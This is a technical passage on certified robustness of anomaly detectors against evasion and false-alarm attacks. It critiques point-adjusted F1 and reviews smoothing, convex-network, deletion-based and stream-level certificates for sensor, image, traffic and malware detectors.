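The certified share also combines the two kinds of decision. Only about 4% of the server data is anomalous, so a detector could reach COUTA's share of 78% without certifying any anomalies. If anomalous windows are as common as anomalous time steps, the same is true of 20 of the 24 combinations. A plant operator worried about hidden faults can therefore learn very little from the certified share.

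### Counting certified decisions on each side

Liu and colleagues build a separate certified confusion matrix for each attack. They choose an attack budget t and assume the attacker can flip any decision not certified up to t.

For evasion attacks, an anomalous window counts as a true positive only if its alarm is certified up to t. All other anomalous windows count as false negatives, and the counts for normal windows stay the same as on clean data. For false-alarm attacks, a normal window counts as a true negative only if the absence of an alarm is certified up to t. All other normal windows count as false positives, and the counts for anomalous windows don't change.

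Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 windows, 50 of them anomalous. Without an attack, it catches 40 anomalies and raises 20 false alarms. At the chosen attack budget, the certificate covers 25 of the 40 detected anomalies and 700 of the 930 normal windows that the detector correctly left unflagged.

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
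| No attack | 40 | 10 | 20 | 930 | 80% | 2.1% | 0.73 | 0.970 |
| Evasion | 25 | 25 | 20 | 930 | 50% | 2.1% | 0.53 | 0.955 |
| False-alarm attack | 40 | 10 | 250 | 700 | 80% | 26.3% | 0.24 | 0.740 |
| Both at once | 25 | 25 | 250 | 700 | 50% | 26.3% | 0.15 | 0.725 |

Liu and colleagues do not construct the matrix in the last row, but an attacker who can alter any window can try both to hide anomalies and to cause false alarms. The guaranteed F1-score against such an attacker is 0.15, whereas a defender who reads only the two separate F1-scores would expect at least 0.24.

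Certified accuracy is a poor guide to evasion. In the example it remains at 0.955 even though half of the anomalies may go undetected.

The certified F1-scores don't show which attack the detector resists better. It certifies 75% of the normal windows it classifies correctly but only 62.5% of the anomalous ones, yet its F1 is much lower under the false-alarm attack. Normal windows are so common that losing a quarter of the correctly classified ones adds 230 false positives, whereas evasion adds 15 misses.

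A defender worried about hidden anomalies needs to know the certified recall, which is 50% here. For false alarms, the highest rate an attacker could cause is useful, but the number per day is more useful. At one window a minute, 250 false alarms per 1,000 windows is 360 a day. These figures are worst cases, since some of the uncertified decisions would probably stay the same under attack.

All these figures depend on the threshold. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, avoid this by calculating the certified detection and false-alarm rates at every threshold and combining them into a certified AUC. They tested their method on detecting defects in product photographs. With noise of σ = 0.25 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, the certified AUC was 98.2% for metal grids but 12.4% for bottles. Their theorem mistakenly refers to the average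 score, but the radius is valid for a majority vote. The two can differ: if 60% of the copies score 3.1 and the rest score 0, most exceed a threshold of 3 but the average is 1.86. A certified AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator with a fixed threshold still needs the two rates at that threshold.

### Why the F1-scores look so good

Liu and colleagues report point-adjusted F1-scores, which count a whole anomaly as detected if the detector flags a single time step within it. The rationale is that operators need only one alert to act. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that point adjustment can also give random guessing excellent scores.

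Suppose a detector flags each time step at random with probability a. Its chance of getting credit for a whole anomaly of length m is

1 − (1 − a)^m.

With a = 1%, that comes to 1% for an anomaly of one step, about 60% for 90 steps (the average length in the server data) and more than 99.99% for 1,000 steps. The false-alarm rate is 1% for all three lengths.

Kim and colleagues gave every window a random score and chose the threshold that produced the best F1. The table compares their results with those of Liu and colleagues' smoothed detectors.

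| Data | Random scores, no adjustment | Random scores, point-adjusted | Three smoothed detectors, point-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP | 0.227 | 0.961 | 0.719 to 0.961 |
| MSL | 0.190 | 0.931 | 0.706 to 0.910 |
| Servers | 0.080 | 0.804 | 0.624 to 0.755 |

None of the nine smoothed detectors beat random scores, and the best one on SMAP only matched them. A high point-adjusted F1 therefore cannot prove that a detector does better than chance. These detectors still might, because the two studies may have chosen thresholds differently.

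Point adjustment also distorts the comparison between the two attacks. If an attacker hid all but the last minute of the longest anomaly in the server data, which lasts 3,161 minutes, the detector would still get full credit for finding it. But every minute of a false alarm counts against the detector. A fall in point-adjusted F1 is therefore much more likely to reflect false alarms than delayed or partly hidden anomalies.

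In *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2026) set out nine properties that a good metric should have and checked 37 metrics against them. No metric had all nine, and point-adjusted F1 had three. Its score rises when a detector catches an additional anomaly, doesn't depend on when false alarms happen, and falls when there is a false alarm in an otherwise quiet stretch. But the score doesn't rise when alarms come earlier, and it doesn't always rise when there are fewer false alarms. Because the metric counts time steps, ten separate one-minute false alarms lower the score no more than a single ten-minute one.

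Wagner and colleagues propose a metric, ALARM, that weighs detected anomalies against the number of separate false alarms. By default, two false alarms cancel out one detected anomaly. When they compared 20 methods on part of the server data, most raised so many false alarms that they came close to random guessing. Operators using such detectors would have little patience for extra alarms caused by an attacker.

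Random detectors are less likely to score well on other metrics, provided that researchers report every run. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested random detectors on the 250 series of the UCR archive. A single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector's AUROC on 4% of the series, but the best of 41 attempts did so on 60%. For the area under the precision-recall curve, the share rose only from 2% to 8%. Lyu therefore recommends that researchers use metrics based on precision and recall and state how many runs they tried.

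Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argue that much of the field's recent progress may be illusory because popular benchmarks are flawed. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) lists wrong labels, trivial anomalies, unrealistic numbers of anomalies and records that end soon after a failure, and names the server data, SMAP and MSL among the affected datasets. Almost a third of the SWAN data is anomalous, which would be very unusual in a working plant. Certification results on datasets with trivial anomalies may overstate the protection for subtle faults, because a detector will probably flag nearly every noisy copy of an obvious anomaly, which gives that anomaly a large ℓ2 radius.

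Kim and colleagues also found that simple baselines do surprisingly well. Without point adjustment, using the size of the readings as the anomaly score gave an F1 of 0.494 on the server data. Only one of seven published detectors scored higher, at 0.529. Kim and colleagues suggest giving credit for a whole anomaly only if the detector flags at least K% of it.

These problems affect the most direct evidence on evasion. Liu and colleagues plot certified F1 and accuracy separately for the two attacks, but only for COUTA on SMAP and MSL. On SMAP with σ = 1.0, certified F1 under evasion is about 0.5 at a budget of 0.2. They probably used point adjustment here too, since the seven detectors that Kim and colleagues compared reached an F1 of at most 0.333 on SMAP without it.

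If so, the certified recall can be calculated. The clean F1 at this setting was 0.961, so there were very few false positives. If their number stays the same, an F1 of 0.5 corresponds to a recall between 33% and 36%. An alarm is therefore guaranteed only for anomalies that make up about a third of the anomalous time, and correcting the radius formula would lower that share further.

### What happened under attack

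Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA on four datasets with the DTW-based method of Belkhouja and colleagues, using a budget of 1.0. They compared the undefended detector, one with an ℓ2-certified defence and one with their own DTW-certified defence. The table gives the F1-scores, along with the smoothed detector's clean scores from the earlier experiment for comparison.

| Data | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | ℓ2 defence, attacked | DTW defence, attacked | DTW defence, no attack |
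|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 | 0.706 |
| Servers | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 | 0.624 |
| Water | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 | 0.598 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 | 0.949 |

The DTW defence scored best under attack on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs guarantees in DTW distance.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because the certificates did not cover the attack. Liu and colleagues write that the attack budget of 1.0 exceeds an average certified radius of 0.5, but their results for COUTA at σ = 0.5 show averages between 0.022 and 0.232. The largest radius of any window in the four attacked datasets was 0.534. If the attack test used the same noise level, no window had a guarantee at this budget.

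Computing a certificate also doesn't change a smoothed detector's decisions. It raises the same alarms whether the defender calculates an ℓ2 radius, a DTW radius or neither. A majority vote and a median score lead to the same decision if the detector, noise and threshold are the same. Liu and colleagues must therefore have built the two defences differently. The denoiser is one possible reason for the different results, and averaging the scores instead of taking their median is another. Changing one component at a time would test these explanations.

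Some of the gain may be unrelated to the attack. On UCR-1, smoothing had already raised COUTA's clean F1 from 0.672 to 0.949, and Liu and colleagues do not report a clean score for the ℓ2 defence. Some of the gain may also be due to chance. Undefended COUTA scored 0.675 on the server data in one experiment and 0.575 in another. That 0.10 difference is about as large as the DTW defence's advantage over the ℓ2 defence on every dataset except UCR-1, where the advantage was 0.187.

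UCR-1 shows what kind of errors the attack caused. Every series in the UCR archive has exactly one anomaly, and in UCR-1 it lasts about 620 of the 44,795 time steps. With point adjustment, a detector that misses it scores 0, and one that catches any part of it gets credit for all 620 steps. A score above 0 therefore means that the detector caught the anomaly, and the number of false-alarm steps follows from

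FP = 1,240 × (1/F1 − 1).

| UCR-1 | F1 | False-alarm steps |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no attack | 0.682 | about 580 |
| Undefended, attacked | 0.084 | about 13,500 |
| ℓ2 defence, attacked | 0.761 | about 390 |
| DTW defence, attacked | 0.948 | about 70 |

If each reported score comes from a single run with a fixed threshold, the attack never hid the anomaly, even from the undefended detector. It only caused false alarms, on about 30% of the normal time steps. The DTW defence's advantage over the ℓ2 defence is about 320 time steps out of roughly 44,000. If Liu and colleagues instead picked the best threshold again after each attack, the attack may also have lowered the anomaly's score. Operators couldn't re-pick the threshold this way because they don't know which windows are anomalous.

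On MSL, the smoothed detector scored higher with the attack (0.784) than without it (0.706). An attacker with full knowledge would have done better by leaving the data unchanged, so either the runs differed or the attack was poorly suited to the smoothed detector. Liu and colleagues do not say whether their attacker accounted for the random noise.

An attacker can account for a detector's randomness by averaging over many random draws when working out each change to the input. When Cao, Lin and Chen attacked their own randomised image detector this way, its average AUC under attack fell from 81.3% to 73.9%. For pictures of cashew nuts, it fell from 72.4% to 51.2%, about as good as guessing.

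## Can a detector be certified against one kind of attack only?

At its default setting, percentile smoothing protects alarms and quiet windows equally, but many defenders need only one kind of protection. A thief with a stolen card wants the bank's fraud detector to stay silent and gains nothing if it blocks an honest customer. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, make the same point about spammers, who only want the filter to let their messages through. They call the class that needs protection the sensitive class, which for a defender worried about evasion is the anomalies. In a plant that shuts down automatically when an alarm sounds, false alarms may be the greater danger, which would make normal windows the sensitive class.

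Certifying a detector against only one kind of attack can give a larger certified radius for that attack, or require much less computation. However, a one-sided radius means little without the detector's error rate on the other side, since a detector that always raises an alarm can never be evaded.

### Convex scores

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The squared distance from a normal profile is one example. A convex function also never falls below its tangent planes, which are flat surfaces that touch the graph at one point and have the same slope there. The score and slope at one window therefore limit how low the score can be at any other window:

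f(x′) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(x′ − x) ≥ f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖ × ‖x′ − x‖.

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the score changes with each reading. If the score at x is above the threshold γ, the alarm survives every ℓ2 change smaller than

(f(x) − γ) / ‖∇f(x)‖.

The tank detector can use squared distance without changing any decision, as long as the threshold changes from 3 to 9. Its anomalous window (50, 53, 54, 50) then has a score of 25 and a gradient of length 10, so the guaranteed radius is (25 − 9)/10 = 1.6. The true radius is 2. The bound falls short because the tangent plane keeps descending at the same rate, while the real score flattens out as the window approaches the normal profile. For a window at distance s from the profile and an alarm distance of t, the formula gives

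(s² − t²)/(2s) = (s − t) × ½(1 + t/s),

where s − t is the true radius. The result is almost exact for anomalies just over the threshold, but only about half the true radius for extreme ones.

Using the distance instead of its square solves this. Like the square, the distance is convex, but its slope is 1 everywhere except at the profile itself, and the formula gives exactly 2. Both versions of the detector raise the same alarms, so a defender can use whichever gives the larger certificate.

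The argument also works for detectors that reconstruct each window with a linear model, such as principal component analysis. The difference between the window and its reconstruction is a linear function of the readings plus a constant, so its length, the reconstruction error, is convex. Deep reconstruction detectors are not linear, and their error is generally not convex.

Convexity gives no such bound for normal windows, because a convex score can rise arbitrarily steeply. Suppose a score stays at 0 until the reading reaches 50.01 cm, then rises by 1,000 per centimetre. At a reading of 50 cm, the score and its slope are both 0, the same as for a detector that never raises an alarm. But an increase of slightly more than 0.013 cm pushes the score above 3.

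A defender can still certify a normal window by running the detector at more points, because a convex score reaches its maximum over a flat-sided region at one of the corners. If the absolute values of the attacker's changes can sum to at most r (an ℓ1 limit), the region has two corners per reading, one with that reading raised by r and one with it lowered by r. Checking a server window of 1,900 readings therefore takes 3,800 runs, and the result is certain. However, the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside this region has a radius of only r/√1,900, or about r/44.

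### Convex neural networks

Pfrommer and colleagues build neural networks with a convex output. After the first layer, they allow only nonnegative weights on the previous layer's outputs, and they use activation functions that are convex and never decrease. Each layer then adds up convex functions, so its output is also convex. One run of the network and one gradient calculation give both the decision and its radius.

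With a convex score, any mixture of two normal windows must also count as normal. This suits a detector whose normal data form one compact group with anomalies all around it, but not a plant with several operating modes. If a tank's level is normally either 20 or 80 centimetres, a convex score cannot flag a level of 50 without also flagging 20 or 80.

To relax this restriction, Pfrommer and colleagues first convert the input into features,

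φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|),

where μ is an average over the dataset. The network g only has to be convex in these features. In the tank example, with μ = 50, the score could be 20 − |x − 50|, with an alarm whenever it is above 0. This flags levels between 30 and 70 but not 20 or 80. The radius becomes

g(φ(x)) / (L × ‖∇g(φ(x))‖),

where L is the most that φ can stretch a distance, here √2. At a level of 50, the formula gives 20/√2, or about 14.1, compared with a true radius of 20.

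Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on malware files converted into 512 × 512-pixel images, with one pixel per byte. The classifier had to tell 2,949 files of one malware family from an equal number drawn from 24 other families, and the mixed group was the sensitive class. Licensing problems kept them from using harmless software, so the test did not measure how well the method separates it from malware.

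The convex network took 0.003 seconds per file, compared with 112 seconds for Gaussian smoothing. Its ℓ1 radii were about a hundred times those of smoothing, while its ℓ2 radii were generally slightly smaller. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 radius of r means that rewriting any r bytes cannot move the file into the other class. Pfrommer and colleagues call this result primarily illustrative, because an attacker can change many bytes by reordering unrelated instructions without changing what the program does.

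The method is especially strong in ℓ1 distance because the denominator then contains the gradient's largest entry rather than its full length. That entry is small when the network doesn't rely heavily on any one byte. Completely rewriting a few sensor readings is a similar case, so the method could suit detectors with many channels.

Convex networks had much more difficulty with harder tasks. One that separated cats from dogs, trained without the extra features or any variation of the training pictures, was right on 73.4% of the training pictures and 57.3% of new ones. Pfrommer and colleagues show that some convex network can classify all the training pictures correctly, so the problem is finding it.

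They also trained convex classifiers for every pair of handwritten digits, and swapping the sensitive digit usually made little difference to the radii. Swapping is less likely to work for anomaly detection. Certifying normal windows this way would require the anomalies to form the convex group, but they can lie in any direction from the normal data.

### Trading one radius for the other

Percentile smoothing can also favour one side, and the defender doesn't need a new network for it. At p = 0.9, the smoothed detector raises an alarm if more than 10% of the noisy copies score above γ, instead of more than half. If a share u of a window's copies scores above γ, the radii are

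evasion: σ(Φ⁻¹(u) + Φ⁻¹(p)), if the window raises an alarm;

false alarm: σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − u) − Φ⁻¹(p)), if it does not.

Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, moving p from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 1.28σ to the radius of every existing alarm and takes 1.28σ from every window that stays quiet. Windows with between 10% and 50% of their copies above γ now raise an alarm. With 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, sampling limits Φ⁻¹(u) and Φ⁻¹(1 − u) to about 2.46, which gives these largest possible radii:

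| p | Share of copies above γ needed for an alarm | Largest evasion radius | Largest false-alarm radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | more than 90% | 1.18σ | 3.74σ |
| 0.50 | more than 50% | 2.46σ | 2.46σ |
| 0.75 | more than 25% | 3.14σ | 1.79σ |
| 0.90 | more than 10% | 3.74σ | 1.18σ |
| 0.99 | more than 1% | 4.79σ | 0.14σ |

The two limits always add up to about 4.93σ. Above p = 0.993, no normal window can get a certificate from 1,000 copies.

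Moving the threshold γ involves a similar trade-off, both in the tank example and in the one-class networks built by Béthune and colleagues. With smoothing, the effect depends on the spread of the noisy scores. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, lowering γ by 1.28s changes the radii as much as raising p from 0.5 to 0.9, but leaves both limits at 2.46σ.

Lowering γ or raising p causes more false alarms even when nobody is attacking. Suppose the median noisy scores of normal windows follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, 1% of them exceed γ, and s is also 1. Lowering γ by 1.28, or raising p to 0.9, then increases the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 15%. At one window a minute, operators would get about 213 false alarms a day instead of 14.

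A defender can avoid this by raising p and γ together. In the same example, raising p to 0.9 and γ by 1.28 changes no decisions, because each window's 90th percentile is 1.28 above its median. Radii calculated from exact percentiles would not change either. With percentiles estimated from samples, however, clear-cut anomalies get larger radii because the sampling limit on those radii is higher. An anomaly with a median score 3.5 above the original threshold can get at most 2.46σ from 1,000 copies at p = 0.5, but typically gets about 3.2σ at p = 0.9 with the higher threshold. Normal windows far below the threshold get smaller radii because their limit drops to 1.18σ.

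### Recognising unfamiliar images

A similar problem arises when an image classifier receives a picture unlike anything in its training data. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify such pictures, often by flagging any that the classifier cannot assign to a class with high confidence. An attacker can evade it by altering an unfamiliar picture until the classifier assigns it to a class, such as "dog", with high confidence.

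*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) certifies only against this kind of evasion. It uses interval bound propagation to calculate an upper limit on the confidence that any allowed change could produce, and trains the network to keep that limit low for unfamiliar pictures. From these limits it computes a guaranteed AUC, a lower bound on the chance that a familiar picture gets a higher confidence than an unfamiliar one after the worst allowed change to the unfamiliar one.

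The guaranteed AUC against changes of up to 8/255 of the full range per pixel value varied widely between datasets. It was 97.3% for a network trained on house numbers when the unfamiliar pictures came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with house numbers, it was only 17.9%, although the AUC without an attack was 95.0%.

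For familiar pictures, the method could guarantee high confidence only against very small changes. An attacker may therefore still get a familiar picture flagged, which is the equivalent of a false alarm.

The same three researchers later said this approach was hard to train and limited accuracy. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) present a classifier that combines provable detection with high accuracy on unaltered pictures. They also adapted attacks to two published defences that had no such proof, and broke both.

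*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) certifies detection in ℓ2 distance for any network without additional training. It also reports high certified robustness for familiar pictures. But even if a picture of a dog is guaranteed to keep the label "dog", an attacker could still lower the classifier's confidence until the detector flags the picture.

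Bitterwolf and his co-authors could train on a huge collection of miscellaneous pictures as examples of unfamiliar input. Plant operators rarely have a comparable collection of anomalies, so this kind of training is harder to apply to sensor data.

### Certificates for network traffic

Wang and colleagues tested BARS, the smoothing method that adapts its noise to each feature, on three detectors. For two of them, Kitsune and CADE, BARS certifies only traffic that the detector accepts. Kitsune flags abnormal packets, and CADE flags traffic that belongs to none of the classes it has learned. The researchers leave out flagged traffic because they expect it to lie far from the decision boundary. These certificates therefore protect only against false alarms, even though evasion is the first threat the paper describes.

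The third system, ACID, sorts traffic into one benign and three malicious classes, and BARS certifies all four. The table shows mean radii for CADE and ACID, computed with BARS's exact formula instead of the approximate one used for the headline results. For CADE, a false alarm means flagging a known kind of traffic as new, even if that traffic is an attack.

| Detector | Traffic class | Protects against | Ordinary smoothing | BARS |
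|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADE | Benign | False alarms | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| CADE | SSH password guessing | False alarms | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| CADE | DoS-Hulk flooding | False alarms | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| CADE | Infiltration | False alarms | 0.094 | 0.163 |
| ACID | Benign | False alarms | 0.312 | 0.230 |
| ACID | FTP password guessing | Evasion | 0.111 | 0.069 |
| ACID | DDoS-HOIC flooding | Evasion | 0.141 | 0.074 |
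| ACID | Botnet | Evasion | 0.342 | 0.205 |

With the exact formula, BARS does better than ordinary smoothing for every class in CADE but worse for every class in ACID, including all three that concern evasion.

Wang and colleagues tune the noise separately for each class, but a detector in live use doesn't know the class of new traffic. If it chooses the noise according to a first guess, an attacker who changes the guess also changes the noise. The proof behind these radii would then no longer apply, because it assumes the same noise before and after the attack.

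Training with the tuned noise reduced CADE's false-alarm rate on unaltered traffic from 3.5% to 1.9%, and CADE still missed no attacks in that test.

*MARS* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach by using the gradient of the smoothed classifier as well as its vote share. It again certifies traffic classes in CADE and ACID, with radii in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distance (the last limits the largest change to any one feature). In nine comparisons with BARS, the largest gain was 93.66%, in the mean ℓ2 radius for SSH password guessing in CADE, and the other eight gains ranged from 0.03% to 7.49%.

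They also altered botnet traffic to try to evade ACID. MARS improved accuracy under an ℓ2 attack by 13.79% over the undefended classifier, but by only 1.7% over BARS. ACID was most sensitive to features that measure the time between packets, so delaying packets is an obvious first attack to try.

CertTA, which Yan and colleagues presented in 2025, covers such delays, along with padding and dummy packets. It certifies the class that a traffic classifier assigns, whether benign or malicious. In their tests with six classifiers, two datasets and three attacks, it gave stronger guarantees than ordinary smoothing, BARS or RS-Del, a method first developed for malware.

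Yan and colleagues also combine the certified classifier with an anomaly detector such as Kitsune. A small change to malicious traffic stays within the certified region, while a large one makes the traffic look abnormal, so the attacker risks detection either way. The researchers report consistently high defence success rates across weak and strong attacks. The combination mainly defends against evasion, because the added anomaly detector has no certificate and an attacker could still make it raise false alarms.

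A certificate can also be limited to the features an attacker can alter. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* adds noise only to those features. The paper's reason is that noise on the others causes abstentions without protecting against any more attacks. If an attacker could alter only 4 of a server's 38 metrics, a 50-step window would need noise on 200 readings instead of 1,900. At σ = 0.5, the noise would have a typical ℓ2 length of about 7.1 instead of 21.8, which should disturb the detector much less. The guarantee would no longer hold if the attacker could alter a fifth metric.

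### Certificates for edited sequences

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies malware detectors against an attacker who inserts, deletes or replaces a limited number of bytes (the edit distance). The method makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte in each copy with probability d, classifies what remains, and takes a vote over the results.

Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes. With probability dʳ, the random deletions remove all of them, and what remains is the same as it would have been for the original file. At most a share 1 − dʳ of the votes can therefore change. If the original decision had a share μ of the votes and needs a share ν to win, it holds as long as μ − 1 + dʳ ≥ ν. The certified radius is

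r = log(1 + ν − μ) / log d, rounded down.

The same bound covers insertions and deletions, although the proof is harder because the remaining bytes no longer line up.

The deletion rate has to be very high. At d = 99.5%, the classifier receives about one byte in 200, and a unanimous vote gives a radius of 138 bytes at ν = 0.5. On one malware dataset, the median radius was 137 bytes, and accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. For 91% of the files, the decision was correct and certified against any 128 edits. On a second dataset, with d = 99%, the median radius was 68 bytes and accuracy fell further, from 98.9% to 86.9%.

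These results treat malicious and clean files alike, but attackers rarely gain from having a clean file flagged. The researchers therefore lowered the share of votes needed to call a file malicious. On the first dataset, this raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy. However, a lower threshold also reduces the maximum radius for clean files. According to the formula, if 5% of the votes are enough for a malicious verdict, malicious files can have a radius of up to 597 bytes, but clean files can have at most 10.

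In principle, the method could also protect a time-series detector against delays. Suppose all the readings at one time step count as a single element, and 90% of the steps in a 50-step window are deleted at random. With a unanimous vote and an alarm threshold of ν = 0.5, the formula gives a radius of 6 edits. This covers a delay of three steps, which inserts three elements at the start of the window and drops three at the end. Unlike the DTW certificate, this radius doesn't depend on how much the readings vary. If the threshold were lowered to 5% of the votes, an alarm could be certified against up to 28 edits, but a normal window could not be certified against even one.

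The detector would have to work with about five of the 50 time steps, which may be too few to recognise many anomalies. A tiny change to every time step would also count as 50 edits. The certificate would therefore protect against an attacker who delays the data or rewrites a few time steps, but not one who slightly alters the whole window.

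## Do certificates for single windows protect a whole stream?

Each certificate described so far covers one window, but a deployed detector judges a new window every minute or even every second. Operators want to know about longer periods, such as whether the detector will catch a fault before it ends or whether a normal day will pass without a forced alarm. Single-window certificates can answer both questions, but they usually give a much stronger guarantee against missing a long fault than against a forced alarm during a normal day.

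### Overlapping windows

Many detectors move their window forward one step at a time (a stride of 1). With 50-step windows, each reading appears in 50 windows, first as the newest and last as the oldest. An attacker who changes one reading by 0.5 therefore changes each of those 50 windows by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5.

One change to a short stretch of a record can flip many consecutive decisions. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) demonstrates this on real readings from a particle accelerator, where a classifier slides along the record to recognise when a crystal is in the right position to steer stray particles. The attack changed only a short stretch of the record, but it made the classifier miss this state in a run of consecutive windows. The paper tests the attack on a single record, which shows that such attacks are possible but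 not how often they succeed.

Overlap doesn't make the certificates invalid. If the change inside each window is within that window's radius, all the decisions hold at once.

### Hiding a fault and disturbing a quiet day

Suppose the attacker can change any one window by an ℓ2 distance of at most b, and operators respond to a single alarm. To hide a fault, the attacker has to silence every window that would have raised an alarm, including the one with the largest certified radius. The detector is therefore sure to catch the fault if

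b < the largest radius among the windows that raise an alarm.

To cause a false alarm, the attacker needs to flip only one window and can pick the weakest. A quiet day is sure to stay free of forced alarms only if

b < the smallest radius among all its windows.

A single window without a certificate reduces this guarantee to zero. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, COUTA's certified share on the server data was 78%. If the share is the same for normal windows, about 317 of a machine's 1,440 windows a day would have no certificate. Even DeepSVDDTS's share of 99.46% on the water data would leave about 8 windows in every 1,440 without one. A defender would need to certify more than 99.93% of windows to expect fewer than one uncertified window a day.

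The guarantee against hidden anomalies also tends to get stronger the longer a fault lasts, because more of its windows have a chance of having a large radius. The guarantee against false alarms gets weaker over a long quiet period, which is more likely to include a window with a small radius, so an attacker who wants a false alarm benefits from waiting.

The guarantee for a fault doesn't cover when the alarm will come. If the alarms during a fault have radii of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, in that order, at least one alarm is guaranteed for any b below 0.9. But an operator who needs an alarm by the second window is guaranteed one only for b below 0.5.

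Operators can shift protection from hidden faults to false alarms by acting only after k alarms in a row. To hide a fault, an attacker then has to break up every run of k alarms. A run survives if b is below the smallest radius among its windows, and one surviving run is enough to detect the fault, so the guarantee is the highest of the runs' smallest radii. To force a false alarm, the attacker has to flip every window in some run of k, including the one with the largest radius, so the guarantee for a quiet stretch is the lowest of the runs' largest radii.

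The table applies this to the fault above and to a quiet stretch whose windows have radii of 0.8, 0.9, 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Alarms in a row needed | Fault safe for b below | Quiet stretch safe for b below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The price is a later alarm, and some short faults may never produce k alarms in a row.

Waiting for several alarms in a row helps less when the weak windows come in long runs. They often will, because neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 readings. The DTW certificate is especially prone to long runs. The 0.42 spike in the earlier example rules out a certificate for 42 of the 50 windows that contain it. In the other eight, the spike is so close to an end that it widens the envelope at fewer steps. Operators would have to wait for 43 alarms in a row before the certified windows on either side offered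 any protection.

### One budget for the whole record

So far, the attacker could change every window by up to b. Limiting the total change to the record instead makes a long fault even harder to hide. The 3,161-minute anomaly in the server data contains 63 non-overlapping 50-minute windows. If each of these windows raises an alarm with a radius of 0.5, the attacker must change each one by at least 0.5 to hide the anomaly. The squared changes add up, so the total ℓ2 change is at least 0.5 × √63, or about 4.0. Causing a false alarm may still take a change of only 0.5, or less if some window has a smaller radius.

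A limit on the total change also restricts how many decisions the attacker can flip at once. Counting the windows whose radius exceeds the budget ignores this, because it allows a different altered record for each window. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) corrects this for networks that label every node in a graph, such as every paper in a citation network. Each label depends only on nearby nodes, so the attacker has to divide the budget between neighbourhoods. On one dataset, accounting for this raised the average number of certifiable changes to node features from 7 to 351.

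The same reasoning works for a stream, where a window takes the place of a neighbourhood. Suppose a day has 1,440 windows, each with a radius of 0.5, and the attacker's total ℓ2 budget is B = 1. Every radius is smaller than the budget, so simple counting guarantees none of the decisions. But a reading's squared change counts in at most T = 50 windows, so the squared changes of all the windows add up to at most T × B² = 50. Each flipped window uses up at least 0.5² = 0.25. The attacker can therefore flip at most

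T B² / r² = 50 / 0.25 = 200 windows,

and at least 1,240 decisions are safe. Changing four well-separated readings by 0.5 each would reach all 200, and operators would see four false alarms of up to 50 minutes each.

This works only because each decision depends on a small part of the record. According to *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022), a collective certificate built from ordinary ℓ2 certificates may guarantee no more decisions than simple counting does. The improvement comes from ignoring changes that cannot affect a given decision, which here are changes outside its window.

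### Errors add up

Each certificate from randomized smoothing has a small chance α of being wrong. At α = 0.001 and one window a second, a detector issues 86,400 certificates a day, and on average up to 86 of them may be invalid. If a certificate is invalid, the true radius may be smaller than the stated one, but the decision won't necessarily flip. Even so, a guarantee for a whole quiet day depends on every certificate issued that day.

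To keep the chance of even one invalid certificate in a day at 0.001, a defender can divide α by the number of windows (the Bonferroni correction):

0.001 / 86,400 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁸.

This works even though the windows overlap, because the chance that at least one certificate fails is at most the sum of the individual chances.

The correction reduces the certified radius surprisingly little. With 1,000 noisy copies per window, the largest radius that smoothing can certify drops from 2.46σ to about 2.09σ for a guarantee covering a day, or from 1.23 to 1.05 at σ = 0.5. Covering a full year lowers it only to 1.98σ. Restoring the original maximum for the daily guarantee takes about 2,650 copies per window. If only 950 of the 1,000 copies agree, the daily correction lowers the radius from 0.72 to about 0.64 at σ = 0.5.

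The guarantee for a fault also needs a correction, because picking the largest of many estimated radii favours those that are too large by chance. If a fault produces 50 alarms, the chance that the chosen certificate is invalid could be as high as 50 × 0.001, or 5%. Dividing α by 50 brings this limit back to 0.1% and lowers the ceiling to about 2.30σ.

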